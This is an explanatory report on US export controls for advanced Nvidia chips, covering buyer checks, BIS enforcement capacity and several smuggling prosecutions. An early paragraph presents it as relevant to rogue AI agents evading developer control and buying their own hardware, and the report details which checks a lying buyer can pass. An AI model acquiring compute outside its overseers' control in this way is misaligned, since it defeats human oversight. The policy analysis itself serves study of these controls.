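# What the smuggling of export-controlled Nvidia chips shows about controls on buying AI hardware

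## How restricted AI chips are sold and where buyers are checked

The United States restricts the export of the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Nvidia, a California company, designs most of these chips, and since October 2022 sellers have needed a government licence to send the best of them to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides on licences and investigates breaches. Large numbers of restricted chips have reached China anyway. Typically, a company in a third country openly buys servers containing them and then sends the servers to China. This is called diversion, which means sending goods to a place or user other than the one declared to the seller or the government. A firm that appears as the buyer but passes the goods to someone else is called a pass-through company.

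The system relies mostly on point-of-sale controls, which check who the buyer is and where the hardware is going before it changes hands. The long record of smuggling shows how well these checks work against buyers with money and a reason to lie. That record matters to people who worry about rogue AI agents (AI systems acting on their own, outside the control of their developer or any lawful operator) because such an agent might try to buy its own hardware and would face some of the same checks.

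### The rules up to the end of 2025

The October 2022 rule covered chips above set limits for computing performance and for the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded these limits, so the company made the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS changed the rule to cover those too. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries, and to buyers anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

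Nvidia again designed a chip to fit under the limit, the H20. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI's statistical study of chip smuggling, Chinese customers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before BIS also began requiring a licence for them in April 2025. Washington lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. This returned the controls to where they had stood in December 2024, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a considerably stronger chip than the H20, to approved customers in China. The terms, which followed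 early in 2026, included security testing in the United States and a 25 percent tariff on chips that enter the country on their way to export, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

The same chip could therefore be freely exportable in March, restricted in May and exportable again in August. Anyone counting smuggled chips has to check which rule applied on the day of each shipment.

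### From Nvidia to the data centre

Suppose someone orders a server with eight Nvidia chips for a data centre in Malaysia. Nvidia's contractors in Taiwan make the chips, and Nvidia sells them to a server maker such as Super Micro, Dell or Asus. Nvidia knows the server maker well but may know much less about who will run the finished server. It can learn more when an order is large. Epoch AI repeats a journalist's account of a $120 million order that was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia's staff.

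The server maker assembles the machine and sells it either directly to a large customer or to a distributor. It knows what its sales staff have seen of the buyer and what the buyer wrote on the purchase order and accompanying forms. Distributors hold stock and sell to resellers, who deal with smaller customers. In these sales, the maker may not have the final buyer's name when the goods leave its warehouse. The reseller has met the customer or at least exchanged emails with it.

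The chain ends at a data centre, whose operator may own the server or only rent out space, power and cooling. The end user, the company that runs the chips, can be different from the operator. It can even be a Chinese company using the chips over the internet. US rules generally allowed this until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

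Whoever sends the server out of the United States must work out whether the shipment needs a licence and, if it does, get one. If the foreign buyer collects the goods, this duty stays with the seller unless the seller has first obtained a specific written statement from the buyer accepting it, according to the International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department agency. US rules still apply once the server is abroad. A Malaysian reseller that ships it on to China makes a "reexport" and needs a licence, just as an American exporter would. A change of end user or end use inside Malaysia is an "in-country transfer" and can need a licence too. BIS can fine a company for an unlicensed shipment without proving intent, but a criminal conviction requires proof that the violation was wilful.

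For companies further up the chain, liability for what a customer did later depends on what they knew. The regulations define knowledge broadly. Being aware that something is highly probable is enough, and officials may infer that awareness from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. But a server maker that sold in good faith to a Malaysian firm is not liable for that firm's next sale. Nvidia and the big server makers, which US prosecutors can reach easily, mostly see only paperwork about the customer, while the reseller that has dealt with the customer directly may be a small foreign company that prosecutors will struggle to reach.

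The party that checks the buyer also earns money from the sale. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to a House committee as head of BIS, Kessler (2026) complained that before 2025 too many businesses had treated export controls as "a cost of doing business". He had reasons to put this strongly, since he was criticising a previous administration and asking for a larger budget, but the incentive he described is real.

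### The checks, and whose word they rest on

An exporter may need a licence because of where the goods are going or who is buying them. Anyone exporting a restricted chip to an address in China has to apply for one. The Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 30,500 applications for all types of goods in fiscal year 2025, taking 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officials can visit the foreign buyer before they decide, in what they call a pre-license check, but they completed only 54 of these worldwide that year, fewer than one for every 500 applications.

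Until November 2026, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were not among the destinations that required a licence. The server in the example therefore needed one only if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. A seller can check company registries for this, but it starts from what the buyer declares about its ownership, and it relies on the buyer alone to learn where the server is going.

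Sellers also check the names in a transaction against the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several government lists. These include the Treasury's list of sanctioned persons and BIS's Entity List, whose members can receive US goods only under special licence requirements. BIS added 142 entities to the Entity List in 2025. Screening requires only the buyer's name and address, so it is cheap and hard to object to. But it finds only parties that officials have already identified, so it will miss a company formed last month.

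End-use certification is a buyer's signed statement of who will use the goods, where and for what. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out what a certificate should contain. The customer gives the address where it will install the servers, the location of its parent's headquarters and, if it plans to resell, the name and address of the next customer. It also promises to obey US export rules and to pass the same obligations on to whoever buys from it. The certificate relies entirely on the buyer's word, so a false one does not stop the sale. It is mainly useful later, when investigators can try to prove that the buyer lied about something specific.

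The May 2025 guidance also contains eleven warning signs, or "red flags", which bear on the seller's duty not to proceed with a sale that it knows will end in a violation. A seller can look some of them up without the buyer's help:

- the customer had never received such chips before October 2022, or has bought far more since;
- it has almost no presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language;
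- its address is close to that of a party on the screening lists;
- it gives only a home address, for a quantity that no individual would use.

Other warning signs depend on the buyer's own answers, such as when a data centre cannot affirm that it has the power, cooling and floor space to run the servers, or a cloud provider will not affirm that its users have their headquarters outside China. A buyer willing to lie can avoid raising either. The signs that a seller can check independently also flag too many honest buyers. For example, a first purchase of AI chips after October 2022 is a warning sign, but many honest companies also started buying them after that date, when the AI boom began.

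BIS tells sellers they may not "self-blind", so choosing not to ask is no defence. The strongest step in the document is a visit to the data centre by the supplier or an independent auditor, which BIS calls a best practice but does not require. It recommends additional scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts and above. That is enough power for several thousand top-end chips, so a buyer of a few servers falls well below the threshold.

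Post-shipment verification is the only check in which an official reliably sees the hardware in person. It takes place after delivery, to check that goods are where the buyer said they would be, so it is not strictly a point-of-sale control. Specialists at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) select shipments using shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports, and an export control officer posted abroad makes the visit. According to the BIS's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program*, officers can check shipments that needed no licence as well as licensed ones, which matters for servers sent to a country like Malaysia.

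The specialists then recommend one of three ratings. "Favorable" means that the buyer is complying, "unfavorable" that something is wrong, and "unverified" that the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the company refused access or could not be found. Either of the last two ratings should put the company on a watch list, and an unfavorable one should also lead to an investigation.

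The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that BIS selected 174 shipments for verification in fiscal year 2024, out of about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong, or roughly one in ten thousand. Over five years it selected 642, and the auditors found 99 of those checks still open in the agency's case system. Nobody had carried out 23 of them. For most of the other 76, an officer had made the visit but no specialist had rated the result and submitted it for closure, and half of these files had been open for more than a year. Thirteen of the 76 had bad results, but BIS did not put the Chinese parties on its watch list until the auditors raised the matter.

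The audit is strong evidence that BIS followed up its own checks badly, but much weaker evidence about the odds that a chip smuggler faces. The figures cover goods of every kind, and BIS presumably looks harder at a rack of AI servers than at an average export. A diverted server also usually leaves the United States with a third country on its papers, so it would not appear in the totals for China and Hong Kong.

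### Sales inside the United States

All of these licence requirements belong to export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* counts shipping or taking an item out of the United States as an export. Under the best-known extension, the "deemed export", giving technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts. A finished server is neither technology nor source code in the regulation's sense. So a seller in Texas needs no licence to sell an H100 server to a buyer in Ohio who will run it there, and has no general duty under export law to find out who the end user is.

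The main exception is General Prohibition Ten, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that bars anyone from going ahead with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Learn Export Compliance's *How Export Regulations Impact Domestic Activities* gives the example of a seller that never exports anything but could still break the law by handing goods to a domestic customer it suspects of planning to send them to China or Iran without a licence. BIS also issues denial orders against people and companies, which can make a domestic deal with them unlawful. Treasury sanctions bar Americans from most dealings with sanctioned persons, wherever the sale takes place.

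The May 2025 BIS guidance also covers domestic sales, to catch goods that will leave the country or serve a forbidden user abroad. It applies several of its red flags to customers "domestic or foreign" and advises sellers to seek certification from both. If a domestic buyer truthfully says they intend to keep the server in the United States, the seller has no export violation to know about.

### What BIS has to work with

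The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a budget of $191 million and 585 positions in fiscal year 2024, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). Its funding had roughly doubled since 2013, with much of the recent money going to controls on Russia, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The budget rose to $235 million in fiscal year 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions that year, Kessler told Congress. Prosecutors in one pending case allege a conspiracy to export $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, about twenty times the unit's yearly budget.

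In mid-2025 BIS had 12 officers abroad, in ten cities. The post in Singapore also covered Malaysia and Australia. In fiscal year 2025 BIS completed 1,840 checks on end users in 73 countries, counting visits before and after shipment, and the officers abroad did about 88 percent of them. If all 12 officers were in post all year, they averaged about 135 checks each, or more than one every two working days, on top of their other duties. At that pace, it seems unlikely that many of the checks included a careful count of serial numbers in a large data centre.

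The number has since grown. In July 2026, Kessler said the agency had 25 enforcement officials overseas and asked for 65, along with $301 million and 669 positions for the whole enforcement unit. At home, the agency's field agents carried an average of 23 cases each in 2025, against 6 to 10 for agents doing comparable work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. Those workload figures come from an agency seeking more money, though Congress appears to have found the case persuasive. The bill described in the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which is not yet law, would give BIS $414.2 million, a little under the $450 million it requested.

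### Four meanings of "leaky"

People who call the chip controls leaky can mean at least four different things, and a control can be leaky in one sense but work well in another.

No one knows what share of attempts to smuggle chips succeed, which is what someone judging a check at the point of sale would most like to know. Epoch AI left attempts known to have failed out of its database, and an order that a salesman quietly turned down leaves no public record. Epoch AI does estimate how much computing capacity was smuggled, measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same capacity. Its central estimate is 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, which is about 3 percent of the world's stock of AI computing power and about a third of China's.

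Export controls can also be judged by how much they add to the cost of a chip. The usual measure is the gray-market premium, which is the resale price of a smuggled chip divided by its ordinary price. The gray market is the trade in chips outside the maker's authorised channels. Epoch AI uses premiums of about 1.5 to 2. A control that every buyer can get around by paying double does not block access to chips, but the higher price will still stop some buyers. The premium also rises when chips are scarce for reasons unrelated to enforcement, so it is an imperfect measure of how hard smuggling is.

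Controls can also delay a buyer. The delay includes the weeks between ordering a machine and switching it on, and the gap between the newest chip on legal sale and the newest one a smuggler can supply. A year's delay matters a great deal to a company racing its competitors but may matter little to a buyer who can wait. BIS's counts of checks and fines don't measure delay.

The detection rate is the share of smuggled chips that investigators or journalists ever learn about. Epoch AI estimates it at between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent that relies on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Detection can come long after the chips have arrived, and it is easier than interception because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments.

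For the same reason, the detection rate is a poor guide to the risk on any single purchase. Suppose each shipment had a 5 percent chance of discovery, independent of the others. A buyer who placed only one order would face that 5 percent chance. A ring that sent twenty shipments would face a 64 percent chance of at least one discovery (1 − 0.95²⁰), and investigators who then worked back through its records could count all twenty as detected.

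## Criminal cases against front companies and small brokers

Between August 2025 and October 2026, US prosecutors announced five cases against small companies and brokers accused of sending restricted Nvidia chips to China or trying to. ALX Solutions and Earthmade Computer both operated near Los Angeles. Janford Realtor, in Tampa, was a real estate agency in name only, according to prosecutors. Hao Global, near Houston, had done no business for almost ten years before it started buying chips. In the fifth case, three men allegedly ordered servers in the name of companies in Thailand.

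The court filings in these cases often record what the buyer told the seller and where the goods went, but courts have tested few of the claims. A criminal complaint rests on an investigator's sworn statement, which only has to establish probable cause. An indictment means that a grand jury approved the charges after hearing only the prosecution's side. A guilty plea is an admission. Hao Global and its owner have pleaded guilty, as has someone who is probably one of the ALX defendants. The other accounts are allegations, and the people accused in them are presumed innocent.

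### American companies that bought and then exported

In four of the cases, a company in the United States obtained the hardware and then sent it abroad. An American supplier needs no licence to sell to such a company, so the supplier's decision to sell depends largely on what the buyer says it will do with the hardware.

Alan Hao Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014 and left it inactive until October 2024, when it began buying H100s and H200s. By May 2025 it had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth from a North Carolina supplier and had paid $53 million, according to the local news report *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* (Covering Katy). It operated from a vacant office suite. The public broadcaster KEDT (2025) reported that the US attorney in Houston described it as a shell company with virtually no assets. More than $50 million for the purchases came from China,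 and the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reports that Hsu received payments through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore.

Hsu produced false end-use certificates stating that the chips would stay in the United States, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). If the supplier believed them, it had no reason to expect an export. But anyone who visited Hao Global's office would have found it empty, and anyone who checked its accounts would have wondered how it could afford tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips. As a first-time buyer, Hao Global also matched one of the red flags in BIS's guidance to sellers, but BIS published that guidance only in the month agents arrested Hsu.

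Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on October 10, 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. He faced up to ten years in prison, and the court set sentencing for February 18, 2026. Because of the guilty pleas, this case is the strongest evidence in the group that a buyer with an empty office and a false certificate could obtain restricted chips in large numbers.

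The $160 million figure covers both chips that Hsu and others exported and chips they only attempted to export, so the quantity exported is uncertain. Fox's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement in a related case, describes a Houston company that is evidently Hao Global and puts its purchases from the supplier at $60 million or more. A supplier is unlikely to have delivered $160 million worth of chips against $53 million in payments, so perhaps a third of the total was delivered. The rest may not have been delivered because the supplier refused, the money ran out or the arrest came first.

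In the Janford case, one supplier may have known where the chips were going. Prosecutors allege that Brian Raymond, who owned an electronics company in Alabama, supplied chips to Janford's owners as part of the conspiracy. *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) reports that the indictment describes his company as a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia processors. A better form or a longer list of warning signs would not have stopped a seller who already knew the destination. Janford's owners also bought from at least one other American company. That company may have been honest, but the word "Realtor" in the buyer's name would have been a warning sign in a sale of AI processors.

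Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 over four shipments of Nvidia chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Two shipments took 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The older chips got through and the newer ones did not, but with only four shipments that could easily be chance. The group received more than $3.89 million from China, and the most serious counts carry up to 20 years in prison each.

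ALX Solutions was founded shortly after the first chip controls, in October 2022. The complaint covers exports of chips worth tens of millions of dollars from then until July 2025. ALX sent a December 2024 shipment and at least 20 earlier ones to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. A freight forwarder arranges transport for other businesses and has no use for AI chips itself, so naming one as the recipient does not identify the end user. But exporting to Singapore or Malaysia did not require a licence at the time, and the papers appeared valid when the goods left, as EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports of a Los Angeles case with the same route.

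The sums are much larger in the case of Earthmade, a small company. Prosecutors say that its owner, Greg Lui, bought more than $300 million worth of restricted servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore. He and others allegedly submitted documents naming false end users and destinations that the rules allowed. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes one order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or some $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy around 1,070 servers. If each held eight H100-class chips, they would account for a little over 1 percent of all the computing capacity smuggled by the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's central estimate.

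In both Californian cases, the payments did not fit a sale to a data centre in Southeast Asia. The companies that supposedly received ALX's goods never paid for them. Companies in Hong Kong and mainland China paid ALX instead, including one that sent $1 million in January 2024. Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. The accused exporters had both the invoices and the bank statements, which together gave good reason to ask who was really buying. Neither their banks, which saw the payments, nor the officials who received the export filings would normally see both.

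Lui's case is at an early stage. Agents arrested him on October 1, 2026, on charges of conspiracy to violate export law, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. In the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official says that Lui allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government". A conviction would not necessarily confirm that the government was the buyer, because prosecutors could prove an unlicensed export to China without proving who the final customer was.

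The ALX case has probably since led to a guilty plea and a prison sentence. In January 2026 a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty to conspiring to export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" (Clough, 2026, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*). In June a court in the same district sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for the same kind of conspiracy (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The link to ALX is an inference from the court, the charge and the sum, which all fit one of the two people accused in that case, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang. If it is right, the sentence was a small fraction of the 20-year maximum for the offence in the original complaint.

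### Shipments stopped in New Jersey

Operation Gatekeeper, the government's name for the investigation that caught Hsu, also led to charges against Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. Both have pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston, according to The Wire China, a business magazine. The most detailed account is Fox's affidavit against Yuan. Fox wrote it to justify an arrest and says in it that he left out much of what he knew.

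Some of the chips bought in Houston had gone to a logistics company's warehouse in New York in March 2025. On May 10, agents interviewed the company's representative and learned that its other warehouse, in New Jersey, held 14 pallets of goods and that 26 more were on the way. A Chinese logistics company had placed the orders, which listed the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets but omitted the contents, which the paperwork would normally include. The representative had seen boxes marked "Nvidia" and had photographs of the goods.

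Two days later, an undercover agent watched two men cover the Nvidia labels with labels for a brand that does not seem to exist. One of the men said the relabeling was for "export purposes". Agents then removed the goods. The people expecting them concluded the undercover agent had stolen them and offered $1 million to get them back. On May 27, six inspectors, at least four of them employees of Yuan's company, opened the boxes and counted the contents, and the $1 million arrived in an account the government had set up. Trucks came for the goods the next morning, but BIS agents openly detained them.

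The detained equipment was worth about $30.3 million and included 91 circuit boards carrying eight H200s each, or 728 chips, along with dozens of servers and boards built around the A100. All of it had passed whatever checks the original sellers made. The few papers in the warehouse indicated that one seller was a Massachusetts retailer and that an Australian company had bought 100 H200s from another seller. Fox alleges that the wider group obtained chips by claiming to buy them for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand.

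After BIS asked for documents, Yuan's associates discussed how to explain the goods, according to messages quoted in the affidavit. They considered presenting Yuan's company as the customer. One planning document described a Colorado company in the chain as a shell that "cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS" and suggested building a simple website for it. Yuan, however, thought BIS would see through altered documents because the dates did not fit. These messages are unusually direct evidence of how well paper checks work. The group seems to have thought it could supply a form or a website on request, but it was much less confident about an investigator who could compare invoices, proof of payment and delivery dates.

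A smaller shipment shows how much agents depended on inside information. On May 28, an employee of Yuan's company who was cooperating with agents told them about boxes of Nvidia chips in its Virginia office. Agents followed the boxes to another warehouse in New Jersey, where the shipping papers listed a destination in Germany and described the contents as electrical controllers. After agents visited, new papers appeared with a different shipper and a destination in Taiwan. A Singapore company had signed the end-use certificates. BIS detained the shipment on June 6, and agents who opened its 26 boxes found 85 A100s worth about $663,000. Fox does not mention any carrier, warehouse or freight forwarder reporting suspicions on its own, although one of the warehouses handled only imports.

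Earlier shipments had probably left the United States. From March 12 to at least May 13, 2025, a New York shipping company filed export declarations for goods described as adapters, marking them "no license required" and leaving the classification field blank. The declared destination was an air freight facility near Toronto. Agents believe a March consignment of 23 items contained Nvidia chips and reached Hong Kong. The exporter or its agent fills in these declarations, and for two months nobody appears to have noticed the blank field and stopped the goods. The declarations later helped agents reconstruct the route.

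### The order that two companies questioned

In October 2023, Tommy Shad English of Atlanta ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a hardware company in California. He said he was acting for a company in Thailand. 600 of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China or another country with heightened export requirements. In January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

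In emails about the seller's upcoming compliance review, English asked the seller to add his two partners, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, to the conversation. The seller replied that Zheng's firm was in China and that it was "odd" that the list included nobody from the Thai buyer. It added that American companies could not sell to businesses or end users with headquarters in China. In early February the chipmaker did its own review. It tried but failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the purchase was never completed.

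The certificate did not stop the order. English signed it when he placed the order, and the seller went on to accept a deposit. The trouble began when people at two companies checked whether the certificate was true. They were partly lucky, because English himself drew attention to the Chinese connection by including his partners on the email, which a more careful buyer would not have done. It is more encouraging that the chip maker looked for a genuine end user in Thailand and could not find one. A buyer needs more than a signature to pass that kind of check, because there has to be a real company there that can show it will run 600 servers. But the seller's discovery may have prompted the chip maker's review, and the Justice Department does not say whether the review would have happened anyway.

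English returned to the same seller in April 2024 to order 500 servers in the name of another Thai company. He again signed a certificate and again received no servers. Prosecutors have not said why. Either the seller had not barred him after the first order, or he expected it not to connect the two orders. A company that questions an order can stop that order, but the buyer can try again under another name, with the same seller or a different one.

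The three may have been trying elsewhere too. In March 2024, Kelly drafted a message inviting others to act as a "pass through partner" for customers in China, and claimed profits of millions of dollars per order. Zheng told him to remove every mention of China. Kelly may have exaggerated the profits to recruit partners, and the charges describe no completed sale. In an earlier exchange about company details that a supplier wanted to see, English wrote that he had faked them weeks before.

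The $170 million order for Thailand may have met more resistance than Hao Global's purchases because of its size and declared destination. Such an order gives a chip maker an obvious reason to ask about the data centre, and the mandatory Nvidia inspection that Epoch AI reported concerned an order of similar size. Hao Global claimed to be buying for use inside the United States. Earthmade allegedly bought more than either of them, but the one order that Kovar describes was for only $7.6 million. If sellers look hard only at big orders, a large total can reach China through smaller orders without attracting attention. Three cases are too few to establish that pattern, though it fits the incentives of a seller with a limited compliance budget.

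### What buyers ordered and what reached China

| Case | Declared buyer or destination | Amount ordered or handled | What reached China | Effect of the checks | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | Hao Global, for use in the US | $160.8 million of H100s and H200s, with $53 million paid | Some of the chips; amount not stated | False certificates failed to stop purchases | Company and owner pleaded guilty, October 2025; sentencing date set for February 2026 |
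| Gong and Yuan, New York and Virginia | Companies in the US and third countries | $30.3 million of equipment; a separate batch of 85 A100s | Neither of these; agents believe that an earlier consignment reached Hong Kong | Sales went through; agents then stopped the goods | Both pleaded not guilty |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Janford; goods sent through Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100s, ten H100 supercomputers, 50 H200s | 400 A100s, allegedly | One supplier allegedly took part; agents stopped two of four shipments | Four people charged, November 2025 |
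| ALX Solutions, California | Shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars, in at least 21 shipments | Most or all, allegedly | Export papers did not stop the shipments | Probably one guilty plea, January 2026, and a sentence of a year and a day, June 2026 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Two companies in Thailand | 750 servers for $170 million, then 500 more | None | Seller and chip maker questioned the first order; both orders failed | Three people charged, March 2026 |
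| Earthmade, California | False end users; goods sent through Malaysia and Singapore | Servers worth more than $300 million | All, allegedly | False documents failed to stop purchases or exports | Owner charged and arrested, autumn 2026 |

The largest figures in the announcements for Hao Global, the Thai orders and Earthmade add up to about $630 million, but that total overstates what China received. The Thai orders contributed nothing, and Hao Global's payments suggest that it received goods worth perhaps $50 million to $60 million. The amount that may have left the country is therefore closer to $360 million, and more than four fifths of it comes from allegations against Earthmade that no court has yet tested. The table also doesn't measure how often checks fail. In the New Jersey case, for example, the sellers handed the goods to the wrong people, even though the goods never reached China.

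### How investigators found out, and how late

None of the announcements says that a seller's report started the investigation. Two hint that businesses helped. A Homeland Security official said the Zheng case highlighted partnerships with industry, and an FBI official thanked private-sector partners after Lui's arrest. Officials often say such things, so these remarks are weak evidence that a seller reported either scheme. If the California company did report English's order, its check did more good than the failed sale alone suggests.

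Once investigators suspected ALX, they compared export records with business records and company websites, and found that the declared recipients had not paid. They then searched the office and found the defendants' phones, which contained messages about sending chips through Malaysia. The complaints against Zheng, Kelly and English rely heavily on their text messages. In New Jersey, agents had help from the logistics company's representative, an undercover officer and an employee inside Yuan's firm. The announcement of the Janford charges does not explain how the investigation began.

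Sellers cannot get most of this evidence. A distributor cannot seize a customer's phone or send an undercover agent to their warehouse, and it would struggle to get their bank records. It can visit an office, ask for accounts or try to speak to the end user, and in Hao Global's case an office visit alone might have been enough. So the success of these investigations shows little about whether a seller could have caught the same buyers from a certificate and a company registration, and more about what happens to people who leave a trail of messages, payments and helpers.

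Enforcement often took years. Earthmade's alleged exports ended in 2024, and authorities arrested Lui in October 2026. Prosecutors charged Zheng and his partners more than two years after the chip maker's review. ALX allegedly exported chips for almost three years before its owners were arrested. In the Janford case, the arrests came ten months after the two successful shipments ended. Agents caught Hsu faster, within about seven months of his first purchases, but by then he had obtained tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

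Seizing a shipment did not always end a scheme either. CyberScoop reports that BIS seized Nvidia boards in Atlanta in February 2025 because the shipping information was wrong, and that the Houston company was collecting more chips from its supplier a month later. This does not necessarily mean the seizure failed, because investigators sometimes let a scheme run to identify more of the people in it.

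### Who gets prosecuted

Prosecutors write about the people they caught, and they can most easily catch people in the United States. Most of the named defendants lived there. Zheng lived in Hong Kong and Yuan in Canada, but agents arrested Yuan in Virginia, and Zheng appeared before a judge in California the day after his arrest. Fox's affidavit lists the people who appear to have directed matters from China only as numbered co-conspirators. None of the announcements mentions charges against the companies in Malaysia and Singapore that received the goods.

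These cases may not be representative of smuggling as a whole. A server built in Taiwan can go to a reseller in Malaysia and on to China without passing through an American warehouse, and investigators in Houston or Los Angeles are less likely to find it. American front companies may therefore be prominent in these cases more because American police can reach them than because smugglers usually use them. The domestic sale is probably a less common weak point than its appearance in four out of five cases suggests.

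The defendants may also be less careful than the average smuggler. They discussed faked documents by text message, used a company with an unsuitable name and, in one case, copied a Chinese partner into an email about compliance. Such mistakes make people easier to prosecute, so these cases don't show that most smuggling is this clumsy, or that a check good enough to catch English would catch someone more careful about what they put in emails.

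The record is also biased in the other direction, because a seller who turns away a doubtful customer usually leaves no public trace of it, only perhaps a note in a sales file. English's order became public only because he and his partners had left enough evidence for a criminal case. Hundreds of similar refusals may never have reached a prosecutor, and counting them would make point-of-sale controls look considerably more effective. But a buyer refused once may succeed with the next seller, so even a full count of refusals would not show how many buyers failed to get the chips.

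Court proceedings could settle some of the disputed facts, but slowly. In June 2026 a Houston judge postponed the trial in an Nvidia smuggling case, apparently that of Gong and Yuan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). In the same order, he withdrew his earlier demand that prosecutors produce internal White House material on the decision to permit H200 sales to China. The dispute arose partly because the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on the day that President Trump made that decision public, and many of the chips in the case were H200s.

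EconoTimes also reports that a court excluded key evidence in one of five prosecutions, a group that includes Janford, the Houston case and the indictment over servers made by Super Micro. It does not identify the case or give the court's reasons. Courts exclude evidence for several reasons, including how investigators obtained it, so the ruling does not by itself make the allegations false. But prosecutors in that case may have to prove their account without the excluded evidence.

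The cases are most useful as proof that particular checks can fail. One admitted example establishes that a supplier sold restricted chips to a shell company in reliance on a false certificate, but five cases are too few to show how often that happens. Investigators in Houston, Tampa, Los Angeles and Atlanta described much the same weakness, in which someone lied about the end user or the destination and the sale or shipment usually went ahead. The first Thai order is the only one for which the public papers describe a company trying to verify the end user independently, and that order failed. Other companies may have tried too, since prosecutors have little reason to describe a check that the defendant passed. Nvidia and the large server makers could disclose how many orders they have investigated in this way and how many they refused.

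## Audits and insiders: the Super Micro and Taiwan cases

In most of the broker cases, the sellers seem to have relied on what the buyer told them. Super Micro and Nvidia, however, held up shipments to some of their larger customers, asked for proof of data-centre space and sent people to look. Prosecutors in New York and Taiwan allege that restricted servers reached China anyway, in both cases with help from people who worked for the sellers.

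### The sales to Company-1

In March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro in 1993, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has pleaded guilty. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, so all claims about them here are allegations.

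Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. They allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went to China.

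The conspiracy began around October 2023 and involved servers with H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A buyer identified as Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of these servers in 2024 and 2025. Company-1 became one of Super Micro's 15 largest customers, according to Gerut's *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (2026).

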